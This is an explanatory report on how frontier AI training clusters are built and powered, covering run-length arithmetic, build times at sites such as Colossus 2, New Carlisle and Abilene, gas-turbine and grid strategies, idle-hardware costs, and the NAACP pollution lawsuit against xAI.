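# Building very large AI training clusters at speed: engineering, safety testing and outside verification

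## What is a frontier training cluster, and how does it set the length of a training run?

A frontier training cluster is a very large group of computers, joined by a fast network, that a company uses to train an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The main users of the largest clusters are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. The chips are called accelerators because they are designed for the arithmetic of AI, and they include Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

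Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well and, later, until it behaves as its developer wants. A large model has billions or trillions of parameters, and a single fast chip would need roughly 40,000 years to complete the training run worked out below. Companies therefore use a hundred thousand chips or more at once, and the size of the cluster directly affects how long the run takes. It has much less effect on how long it takes to build the cluster before the run or test the model afterward.

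### The parts of a cluster

Accelerators sit in servers alongside ordinary processors and memory, and the servers fill cabinets called racks. Chips exchange data faster over short distances, so builders pack those that communicate constantly close together. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10. (Epoch AI is an independent research group that tracks AI computing through satellite images, permits and company documents. Most public figures on large AI data centres come from it.) A cluster of 100,000 such GPUs fills about 1,400 racks.

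Cables and switches connect the racks so that the chips can pool their results at every training step. Storage systems supply the training data and keep checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's state. If the run is interrupted, engineers restart it from the latest checkpoint.

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a rack comes out as heat, and at this density air usually cannot remove it. In most new sites, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release that heat into the atmosphere. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes one exception, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which cools its chips directly with air and has none of the usual outdoor cooling equipment.

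A site gets its power from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines at or near the site, or often from both. Diesel generators usually stand by for outages. IT power is the amount the computers can use, while facility power is the amount the whole site can use, including the cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets facility power at 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 times for others, unless there is better evidence about a particular site.

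The first cluster at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts (MW) of computing power, according to a SpaceX filing with the US securities regulator cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch assumes the 210 MW covers only the GPU servers and adds 14% for other IT equipment, for a total of 239 MW of IT power. At the default ratio of 1.4 between facility power and IT power, the facility would need about 335 MW. Epoch puts the cluster's capital cost at $9.1 billion. For the industry as a whole, it assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works.

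### From empty site to released model

Builders clear the land, put up the buildings, and install the cooling and power equipment, then the racks. Engineers test the installation before handing it over to the people who train models. The largest sites go from bare ground to first operation in under two years, but they open in stages. At New Carlisle, land clearing began in February 2024, and Epoch judges that the first seven buildings were running by June 2025. Eleven more were running by October 2026, and Epoch expects another fourteen in March 2028. A developer can therefore train on one part of a site while builders work on the next, so the cluster may have no single completion date.

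Researchers begin with many smaller training runs to choose the data, model design and training settings. Next comes pre-training, the long phase in which the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour and builds particular skills, often by having the model attempt tasks and rewarding good results. The developer then tests the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards before releasing it.

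These stages overlap. Experiments for a new model can run on an older cluster while the new cluster is being built, and testers can start on a checkpoint before training ends. When Epoch AI compares companies' research spending with their final training runs, it matches each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, because companies do the computing for a model several months before its release. Some gap always separates the end of the heavy computing from the release, and safety testing has to fit into that gap alongside the other remaining work.

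### The formula for run length

Engineers measure a run's training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. By this rule, a model that used one trillion parameters on each of 83 trillion tokens would need about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

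Chips have a theoretical peak speed, in FLOP per second, which no real run reaches. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some of their arithmetic is overhead. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of the theoretical peak that goes into the model's own calculations. A run also loses whole hours to failures and restarts. Effective training time is the share of clock time in which the run makes progress. With these two shares, the length of a run follows by division:

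> run length = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × MFU × effective training time)

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at an MFU of 40% and with no lost time. The cluster would do 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second, so the run would last 12.5 million seconds.

The size of this example is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on about 100,000 H100-class chips, and in mid-2026 it still listed this as the largest training run of known size. Developers publish few such figures, so larger runs may well have taken place since. The 40% and the absence of lost time are assumptions made to keep the numbers round, and the 145 days is not an estimate of how long xAI took.

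Doubling the chips to 200,000 shortens the run from 145 days to about 72. Doubling again shortens it to 36 days, and a third doubling to 18. Each doubling saves half as many days as the one before, while the hardware cost doubles. With 200,000 chips, the company could instead keep the run at 145 days and train the model with 10^27 FLOP, twice the original amount.

These estimates assume that the two shares hold steady as the cluster grows. That is hard to achieve because a larger cluster has more data to move between chips and more parts that can fail. The length of the run is as sensitive to these shares as to the number of chips. With 10% of clock time lost, the base example takes 161 days instead of 145. With an MFU of 30% instead of 40%, it takes 193 days, and the owner would need a third more chips to get back to 145.

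Published MFU figures can mislead because a chip's peak depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. The 10^15 in the example is close to the H100's peak with 16-bit numbers, but with 8-bit numbers the peak is 1.979 × 10^15, and Epoch believes that most frontier runs now use 8 bits. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the same chips doing the same useful work would have an MFU of about 20%. Two companies' MFU figures are little help in judging which runs its cluster better unless both use the same kind of peak.

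### How long a run is worth making

Training runs have become longer even as clusters have grown. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew by about 1.4 times a year. Developers have used their extra chips for bigger runs and have also let those runs take more days.

Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer that starts today is largely committed to today's training methods and chips, while one that waits gets better ones. The formula does not account for this. Suppose that the finishing date is fixed and the developer chooses only when to start. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch's central estimates are that better algorithms triple what a given amount of computing can do each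 year, and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. So g is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, about 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch's 90% range for that limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it expects the trend in run length to reach the limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. The model is simple. It assumes smooth progress, and a developer can avoid part of the penalty by adding newly bought chips during a run. Still, the direction seems right to me to the extent that the inputs are. The run in the base example lasts just under five months and could grow by less than a factor of two. After that, a developer that wants a larger run has to find more chips or use them better. Epoch estimates that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so reaching the limit would increase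 the pressure on cluster building.

### The largest sites now

According to Epoch AI, the largest computing capacity at any one site has doubled every seven months since SpaceX's Colossus 1 opened in the late summer of 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the highest IT power at any one site has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch converts their peak 8-bit speed into H100-equivalents, so the 110,000 processors of the first Colossus 2 cluster count as 278,000.

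In late November 2026 Epoch AI ranked these five sites as the largest in operation, by IT power:

| Site | Chip owner | Users | Operating IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
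| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than the newer Nvidia chips in Texas. The exact figures make the order of the sites look more certain than it is. Epoch's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and the gap between Colossus 2 and New Carlisle is smaller than that. Epoch's database covers perhaps 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%), so it may lack some large sites. China's known sites are much smaller. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

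Company announcements usually give planned power, which can be far above what a site can use today. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin first by planned size, with 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW in the same year, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion 1,632 MW. For Colossus 2, Epoch now projects 1,776 MW in early 2027. Musk wrote on December 6, 2026 that the site would roughly double within about 30 days (Winer, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, 2026). That would mean about 2,500 MW, but Musk did not list the buildings that would provide that capacity.

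Such dates deserve some caution. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives November 1 as the date for the step to 824 MW of IT power, or roughly a gigawatt for the whole facility.

### Training and serving

If all of Colossus 2 worked on the base example, with the same useful speed per H100-equivalent, the run would take about ten days. But a whole site is seldom used for one training run. Its owner can divide it among several customers, and each can use its share for experiments, training or inference (running finished models for users). Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, is an example. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the project's million Trainium2 chips were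 spread over three states and that most were used for inference.

The companies' total computing is divided in the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI business 0.6 million. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing for inference and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing had gone to experiments rather than final training runs. If the same was true in 2025, the runs that produced its released models used well under a quarter of its computing capacity over the year.

 

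### Why companies want to be early

SpaceX told investors in its filing that it brought the first cluster of Colossus 2 online in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. Companies want this speed for several reasons. A run that needs 100,000 new chips cannot start before the chips have power, so a delay to the site can delay the model. A lead in size is also brief. Between June 2025 and May 2026, the record for computing capacity passed back and forth among Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and no site held it for more than about four months. Idle equipment also loses value. A gigawatt of IT power contains about $26 billion of servers and network equipment, and if the same money buys 1.35 times as much computing a year later, that equipment loses about $0.6 billion of its replacement value every month. Early capacity earns money even when its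 owner has no model ready to train. SpaceX rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it in AI models.

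## How quickly can a cluster be built, and what holds it up?

The builders of the largest recent sites on empty land took 16 months or more to go from the first earthworks to the first working chips. xAI took about four months at Colossus 1 and eight at Colossus 2, but both times it started with an existing building. Reaching a full gigawatt takes longer, nearly 16 months at Colossus 2 and more than two years at New Carlisle and Abilene.

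### Build times, site by site

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or building work. It counts a site as operational once documents show live electrical load or images show a finished building with its cooling and power equipment. When it lacks better evidence, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, the usual time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Its third milestone is when the whole facility can draw one gigawatt.

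| Site | Work began | First chips running | Months | 1 GW of facility power | Months from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Apr 2024 | Aug 2024 | 4 | not planned | – |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 8 | Jun 2026 | 16 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 16 | Nov 2026 | 29 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Feb 2024 | Jun 2025 | 16 | Mar 2026 | 25 |
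| Madison, Mississippi (Amazon) | Oct 2023 | Jun 2025 | 21 | not planned | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Jul 2023 | Apr 2026 | 33 | 2027 or 2028, expected | 43 to 58 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | Dec 2024 | Jan 2028, expected | 36 | Jan 2028, expected | 36 |

Most of these dates come from Epoch AI's pages on individual sites, including *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The Hyperion dates and the April 2026 opening in Wisconsin come from Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's database. The gigawatt dates are based on Epoch's power estimate for each stage, converted using its usual ratios between facility power and IT power. Wisconsin's gigawatt date depends on the ratio used. The second building, expected in February 2027, would bring the site to just under or just over a gigawatt, and the next buildings are not expected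 until May 2028.

Some of these dates are uncertain. Epoch inferred that New Carlisle was running on June 23, 2025 because its roofs had been complete for more than five months. It found confirmation only in October, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running there. The choice of start date affects the estimated build time even more. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the start of construction in September 2024, seven months later than Epoch does, and reports that seven buildings were running within seven months of that start. By those dates, the site took less than half as long to build as Epoch estimated.

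Forecasts have mostly been too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach a gigawatt. Abilene and Colossus 2 were each about four months late, and New Carlisle about two. Epoch had expected Fairwater Atlanta to reach a gigawatt in March 2026 and Prometheus in May, but in late November both still seemed to be short of it, though by less than Epoch's margin of error. Forecasts for sites that have yet to open are slipping too. Over the summer, Epoch moved its estimate for the first building at Stargate's site in Shackelford County, Texas, from January to August 2027. It reached the later date by adding six months of installation and testing to a construction deadline in a state filing.

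A wider survey suggests that construction itself has become faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite images to track 138 US projects due to open in 2025, and found build times about five months shorter than in older planning models. Large campuses went up at least as fast as small sites. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, and its figure covers only projects that broke ground. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, but SynMax now expects about 200, totalling around 10 gigawatts. A project that breaks ground is therefore likely to be built quickly, but an announcement is weak evidence that construction will start.

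### Colossus 1

xAI put its first large cluster in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. The first 25,000 chips were running by August 11. On September 2, Musk announced that 100,000 H100s were online and that the job had taken 122 days from start to finish, as Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, reported. Counting back 122 days gives May 3. From Epoch's first sign of work the total is 131 days, so Musk's number holds up well.

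Nvidia said training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. This was possible because the racks arrived assembled and identical. ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour sponsored by the supplier Supermicro, describes racks that each held eight servers, with 64 GPUs in total, and a coolant pump. Eight racks and their network equipment formed a small cluster of 512 GPUs, which technicians could repeat across the building. The factory floor had four halls for about 25,000 GPUs each, and the capacity of one hall matches the number running on August 11. Training may therefore have started before all 100,000 GPUs were working together.

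xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs, which it says took 92 days. Epoch AI puts 168 days between the 100,000 and 200,000 GPU milestones, and dates the second to February 17, 2025. Both figures can be right if xAI counted from the start of the new installation work rather than from the completion of the first 100,000 GPUs.

### Colossus 2

xAI began its second build on March 7, 2025, when it bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and two neighbouring plots totalling 100 acres, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. By August 22 the analysts could count 119 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool roughly 200 megawatts of equipment, or about 110,000 GB200 processors. They estimate that xAI took six months to reach this point, compared with 15 months for Oracle, the developer Crusoe and OpenAI.

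A cluster can have its chillers in place before its computers are running. At Colossus 2, the gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi were only partly connected in early September, and Epoch AI judges that the first 110,000 processors were running by October 19. Colossus 2 was still faster by this stricter measure, taking eight months to go from land clearing to about 200 megawatts of running computers, compared with almost 19 months at Abilene.

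The 91 days in SpaceX's filing cannot cover the whole project. Ninety-one days before October 19 was July 20, and Musk posted a picture of the first installed racks that month. The filing may count from when the racks arrived, in which case its figure is not comparable to the two-year industry benchmark beside it, which is for a whole new site.

Later stages went faster. A second cluster of 110,000 newer GB300 processors was running by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more processors were running by mid-June. The site took eight months to reach its first 239 megawatts of IT power and added about 700 megawatts in the next eight, though outsiders disagree about its size.

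### What saved the time, and at what price

The ready-made building probably saved the most time. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's newsletter, notes that a project on empty land spends most of its first year on grading, foundations, steel and walls. The Electrolux plant already had a heavy floor slab, loading bays and industrial zoning. At New Carlisle, the first roofs were complete about 11 months after land clearing began. Colossus 2 went from start to first operation about nine months faster than New Carlisle, so the warehouse alone could explain the difference.

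A company that buys a building also takes on its location and size. The Memphis factory had about 8 megawatts of power in July 2024, when the city's utility expected the cluster to need as much as 150. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines. According to Cleanview, it had 35 at one point, though its permit covered 15. Colossus 1 has since stopped growing, at 340 megawatts of IT power. Buying a building also stops saving time once the building is full. At Colossus 2, xAI is now putting up a third building from scratch, which Epoch expects to be ready in February 2027.

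Meta also sped up construction by putting computers in large industrial tents, with prefabricated power and cooling modules, instead of permanent buildings. At one site the first structures were up eight weeks after land clearing, and SynMax ranks that project as the fastest in its 2025 data. Meta's 11 projects as a group took longer than the industry average, so the speed was due more to the tents than to the company. SynMax excludes the tents from its typical build times, partly because it considers them riskier to operate.

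Builders save more months by doing jobs in parallel that they once did in sequence. They order chips while the walls go up and install generators while electricians wire the halls. The slowest job then sets the opening date. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* showed that twelve apparently finished tents at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio could not start operating at the end of August 2026 because their power plants were not ready.

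A shortage of chips, or of money to pay for them, can delay a cluster. For Colossus 1, xAI took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, another of Musk's companies, so Tesla's shareholders bore some of the delay. For Colossus 2, Ontiveros and colleagues pointed out in September 2025 that xAI had an allocation of chips from Nvidia before it had raised the money to buy them. If investors had refused, xAI would have owned a building with cooling installed but no chips.

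Renting turbines let xAI start before it had enough grid power, but led to disputes over air permits. A less contentious way to start early is to open a site one hall at a time. Abilene has eight nearly identical buildings, and OpenAI could use the first one 13 months before the last two opened. But chips that arrive over a long period belong to different generations. Colossus 1 now holds H100s, H200s and B200s, and when all the chips in a run must finish each step together, the faster ones wait for the slower ones unless engineers give the faster chips more of the work.

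### Chips, equipment, money and neighbours

Electricity is the most discussed limit on new sites, but a project can stall for other reasons, including a shortage of the parts used to make accelerators. To make an accelerator, manufacturers mount a processor and stacks of very fast memory side by side on a common base, a step known as advanced packaging. Few factories can do this at scale, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the memory. A shortage of packaging capacity or memory reduces the number of accelerators made worldwide and favours buyers with early contracts. The shortage would be hard to see at any one site, because a developer with no chips coming has little reason to finish the data hall.

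Shortages of transformers, switchgear, cooling equipment or electricians are easier to see, because they lengthen the gap between a finished roof and working chips. Two buildings at New Carlisle probably got their roofs in January 2026. Crews were still installing generators and cooling around them in June, and Epoch estimated that they would open in October, nine months after the roofs instead of the usual five. At Abilene, the third and fourth buildings looked complete from above on March 24, but Oracle's statements suggest that they were not running a month later. Epoch's best guess is that they started running in late May. Satellite images don't show whether such a building lacks a transformer, people to connect it, or chips.

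Money has become tighter but has not yet stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. A case study of Anthropic that Epoch published in August still concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier computing. Anthropic is a sought-after company, though, and smaller developers may find it harder to raise money. Abilene also suggests that large sites can still find paying customers. OpenAI gave up a plan to expand that site to 2.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and Microsoft then took the adjoining 900 megawatts.

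Local opposition mostly affects projects before construction starts, so the build times above barely reflect it. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a small site, has banned future data centres. In Saline Township, Michigan, residents opposed another Stargate site, but workers were laying its foundations by March 2026. The largest current dispute is over a SpaceX campus in Cochise County, Arizona, which Musk named Colossus 3 in November. It could draw up to 6 gigawatts. The state's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the county's planning commission to postpone its vote on December 9, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). County supervisors had their staff draft a reply questioning Mayes's authority to ask. SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades and to use treated wastewater. Even if the commission approves the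 plan, state environmental, water and geological agencies still have to review it.

Such fights have not reduced the number of proposals. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals in the first half of 2026, each for more than 100 megawatts. It describes that total as historically high, despite growing problems with power, supply chains, opposition and new laws. So far, opposition seems to influence where companies build clusters more than how many they propose.

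The 2026 evidence suggests that the largest developers wait most often for power and for the equipment that delivers it or removes heat. The finished tents at Prometheus are the clearest example. Finance seems to delay these developers less. Delays from packaging and memory are harder to judge, because a shortage of either would slow every site a little without leaving visible evidence such as a half-finished building.

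### What an idle day costs

Once the chips are in place, waiting becomes expensive. Epoch AI put the cost of a typical site in late 2025 at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was for computing hardware. (That is roughly equivalent to the $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power in its current model.) If the hardware loses its value evenly over a fixed life, the daily loss is its price divided by the number of days in that life:

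> $30 billion / (4 × 365 days) = about $20.5 million a day

The result is inversely proportional to the assumed life, so it rises to $27 million a day with three years and falls to $14 million with six. Four years is a reasonable middle value. It implies a loss of 25% a year, close to the roughly 26% that the replacement value falls in the first year at Epoch's rate of hardware improvement. But old chips can still earn money. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, whose first H100s were then almost two years old.

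At an assumed 8% a year, the cost of capital on the full $44 billion adds nearly $10 million a day to depreciation, and the buildings and other facilities add about $2 million a day if they last 20 years. Lost rent or a late model could cost more than all of this. But the full calculation applies only to hardware that has arrived, sits unused and goes out of date even when switched off. A developer who learns early that a building will be late can postpone delivery of the chips and avoid most of the loss. That is a good reason to bring in the racks last, as xAI did in Memphis.

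Each building at Abilene has about 90 megawatts of server power, so an idle day costs around $1.9 million in depreciation. If the third and fourth buildings were full of chips for the whole two months between looking complete and their estimated opening, the wait cost about $110 million per building. By the same arithmetic, SpaceX's $3.6 billion offer in Arizona would equal less than seven weeks of depreciation on a campus that drew the full 6 gigawatts.

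## How do builders get enough electricity, and what do they accept to get it early?

A large site can wait longer for its grid connection than for its buildings. Developers who won't wait generate their own electricity, mostly with gas turbines, and accept higher costs, more pollution and a less secure supply. Training also causes a problem with any power source, because the chips start and stop computing together and the site's demand can jump by tens of megawatts within a second.

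### Why the grid is slower than the builders

Before a utility connects a site of several hundred megawatts, it studies whether the existing lines and power stations can carry the load when demand peaks. If they can't, someone has to build substations, lines or generators, which need land, permits and equipment. The queue for connections also contains projects that will never go ahead, and the utility can't easily tell which. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts, reports long queues in many regions. Several jurisdictions have suspended new data centres while grid operators work through the backlog.

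The wait for equipment alone can delay a site. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter about the agency's work on AI, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers. The quickest recent builders on empty land had chips running after 16 months. A developer that built as quickly but ordered its transformer on the day it broke ground could have a finished building without power for 8 to 20 months.

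In its annual World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about twice the 485 terawatt-hours used in 2025, and slightly more than the 950 that the agency had projected earlier in the year in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, roughly the United Kingdom's peak demand, and Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, calls power grids, not chips, the real bottleneck. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than all customers there now use at the peak, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney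 reported in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can support. The IEA does not expect developers to build all of these projects.

### Ways round the wait

Renting gas turbines is the quickest way to get power, because the machines already exist and arrive on trailers. They are usually simple-cycle turbines, which release their hot exhaust into the air. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same amount of gas, but it takes longer to build.

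A developer that wants a permanent on-site power plant faces another wait, for turbines. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and *The IEA Weighs in* gives a lead time of five years. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster for data centres at scale. It also calculates that a site without a grid connection needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand to cover breakdowns, maintenance and sudden changes in load.

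Anthropic recently paid $3.4 billion for commitments to 1.7 gigawatts of heavy-duty gas generators, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *How AI is powered* (2026) by Better Data Center Project, a group critical of the industry's use of fossil fuels. That is $2 billion per gigawatt of generators, or $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion per gigawatt of demand after adding the IEA's allowance for spare capacity. These figures exclude fuel and installation. SpaceX's offer of $3.6 billion for grid upgrades in Arizona works out at $0.6 billion per gigawatt, although a grid customer also pays for generation through its bills.

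The generators can still be worth the higher price. At the depreciation rate worked out above, idle chips in a site that draws one gigawatt in total lose about $13 million to $15 million in value a day. Opening six to nine months earlier would avoid enough of that loss to cover the price of the generators. A developer that can postpone its chip deliveries saves less, but it still gains the income from opening sooner.

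A former power station can save more time, since it usually comes with a gas supply, industrial zoning and a transmission line nearby. Batteries only store electricity, so they cover short gaps and busy hours while another source provides the main supply. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

Utilities plan for a few peak hours a year, and a developer that agrees to cut its site's power use in those hours may be able to connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. In a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the startup Emerald AI cut the power of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours while maintaining service quality, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. The cluster had a mix of jobs, and the software could pause or slow the less urgent ones. A single large training run offers less flexibility because the whole run has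 to slow down. Even so, if a utility asked for the same cut on 30 days a year and computing fell in proportion to power, the site would lose only about 0.25% of its annual work.

| Option | Time | Cost | Reliability | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented gas turbines | Months, if units are free | High rent and fuel costs | Needs spare units | High, and local |
| New permanent gas plant | About 5 years for a newly ordered turbine | About $2 billion per GW for generators, plus 30–70% spare capacity | Good with enough spare units | Lower if combined-cycle |
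| Former power station | Months, with rented turbines | Site plus turbines | Depends on the turbines | Depends on the turbines |
| Batteries | Added to another supply | Extra equipment | Cover short gaps only | None on site |
| Agreement to cut use at peaks | Sooner than a full connection | Some lost computing | Same as the grid, outside agreed hours | Same as the grid |

Many developers plan to use gas. Better Data Center Project counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres. *The IEA Weighs in* gives much lower figures for on-site power of all kinds, with 70 gigawatts proposed and 5.6 under construction, nearly all in the United States. The two counts of proposals probably differ in date and definition. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, and even the upper figure is only 15% of the 177 gigawatts planned. As with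 the data centres themselves, most of the announced capacity may never be built, partly because of the five-year wait for turbines.

Speed also affects what kind of plant developers build. Better Data Center Project estimates that about a quarter of the power at Anthropic's contracted US sites will come from on-site gas, and that 80% of that gas capacity will be simple-cycle turbines and engines. It estimates that powering these sites will emit 17 to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2028. This assumes that gas and coal plants meet all the new demand on the grid, which is reasonable in the short term but less so as utilities add other sources. The IEA expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres worldwide to rise 70% by 2030, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

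### Memphis and Southaven

xAI used nearly all of these methods at once for Colossus 2. The turbines at Colossus 1 had already caused protests, and in May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, said that none would go up in Memphis for the new site. In the middle of that year xAI bought a former Duke Energy power station just across the state border, in Southaven, Mississippi. As Ontiveros and colleagues reported, it then laid power lines to the data centre and installed Tesla's large Megapack batteries beside it.

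Mississippi's regulators gave xAI temporary approval to run gas turbines at Southaven for up to 12 months without a permit. By September 2025 it was running seven 35-megawatt turbines there. xAI's Colossus 2 cluster reached a gigawatt in June 2026, about when the temporary approval would have run out, so the company could do most of the build before it needed a full permit.

Most of the turbines came from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a rental company. In September 2025 Solaris owned about 600 megawatts of turbines, of which roughly 400 served xAI. xAI also accounted for 1,140 of the 1,700 megawatts in Solaris's order book, so a competitor that wanted to copy the method would have found two thirds of the orders taken. Of those 1,140 megawatts, about 240 were for Colossus 1 and the other 900 were for a joint venture in which xAI holds 49.9%.

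The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, which allows private groups to enforce pollution rules. It alleges that the company ran dozens of turbines without the required air permits. The plant allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, and formaldehyde can cause cancer. Residents have also filed a proposed class action over noise that they say has lowered the value of their homes, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

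xAI argued that the turbines counted as "mobile sources", that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, and that private enforcement of the act was unconstitutional. Judge Debra Brown rejected all three arguments on October 30, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). xAI has also told a federal appeals court, in a bid to pause the case, that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting.

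The federal government has sided with xAI, and the Justice Department claimed the power to end the suit. Brown let the government join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has this power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argues the residents' side in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), calling such suits "an essential backstop" for communities when regulators fail to act.

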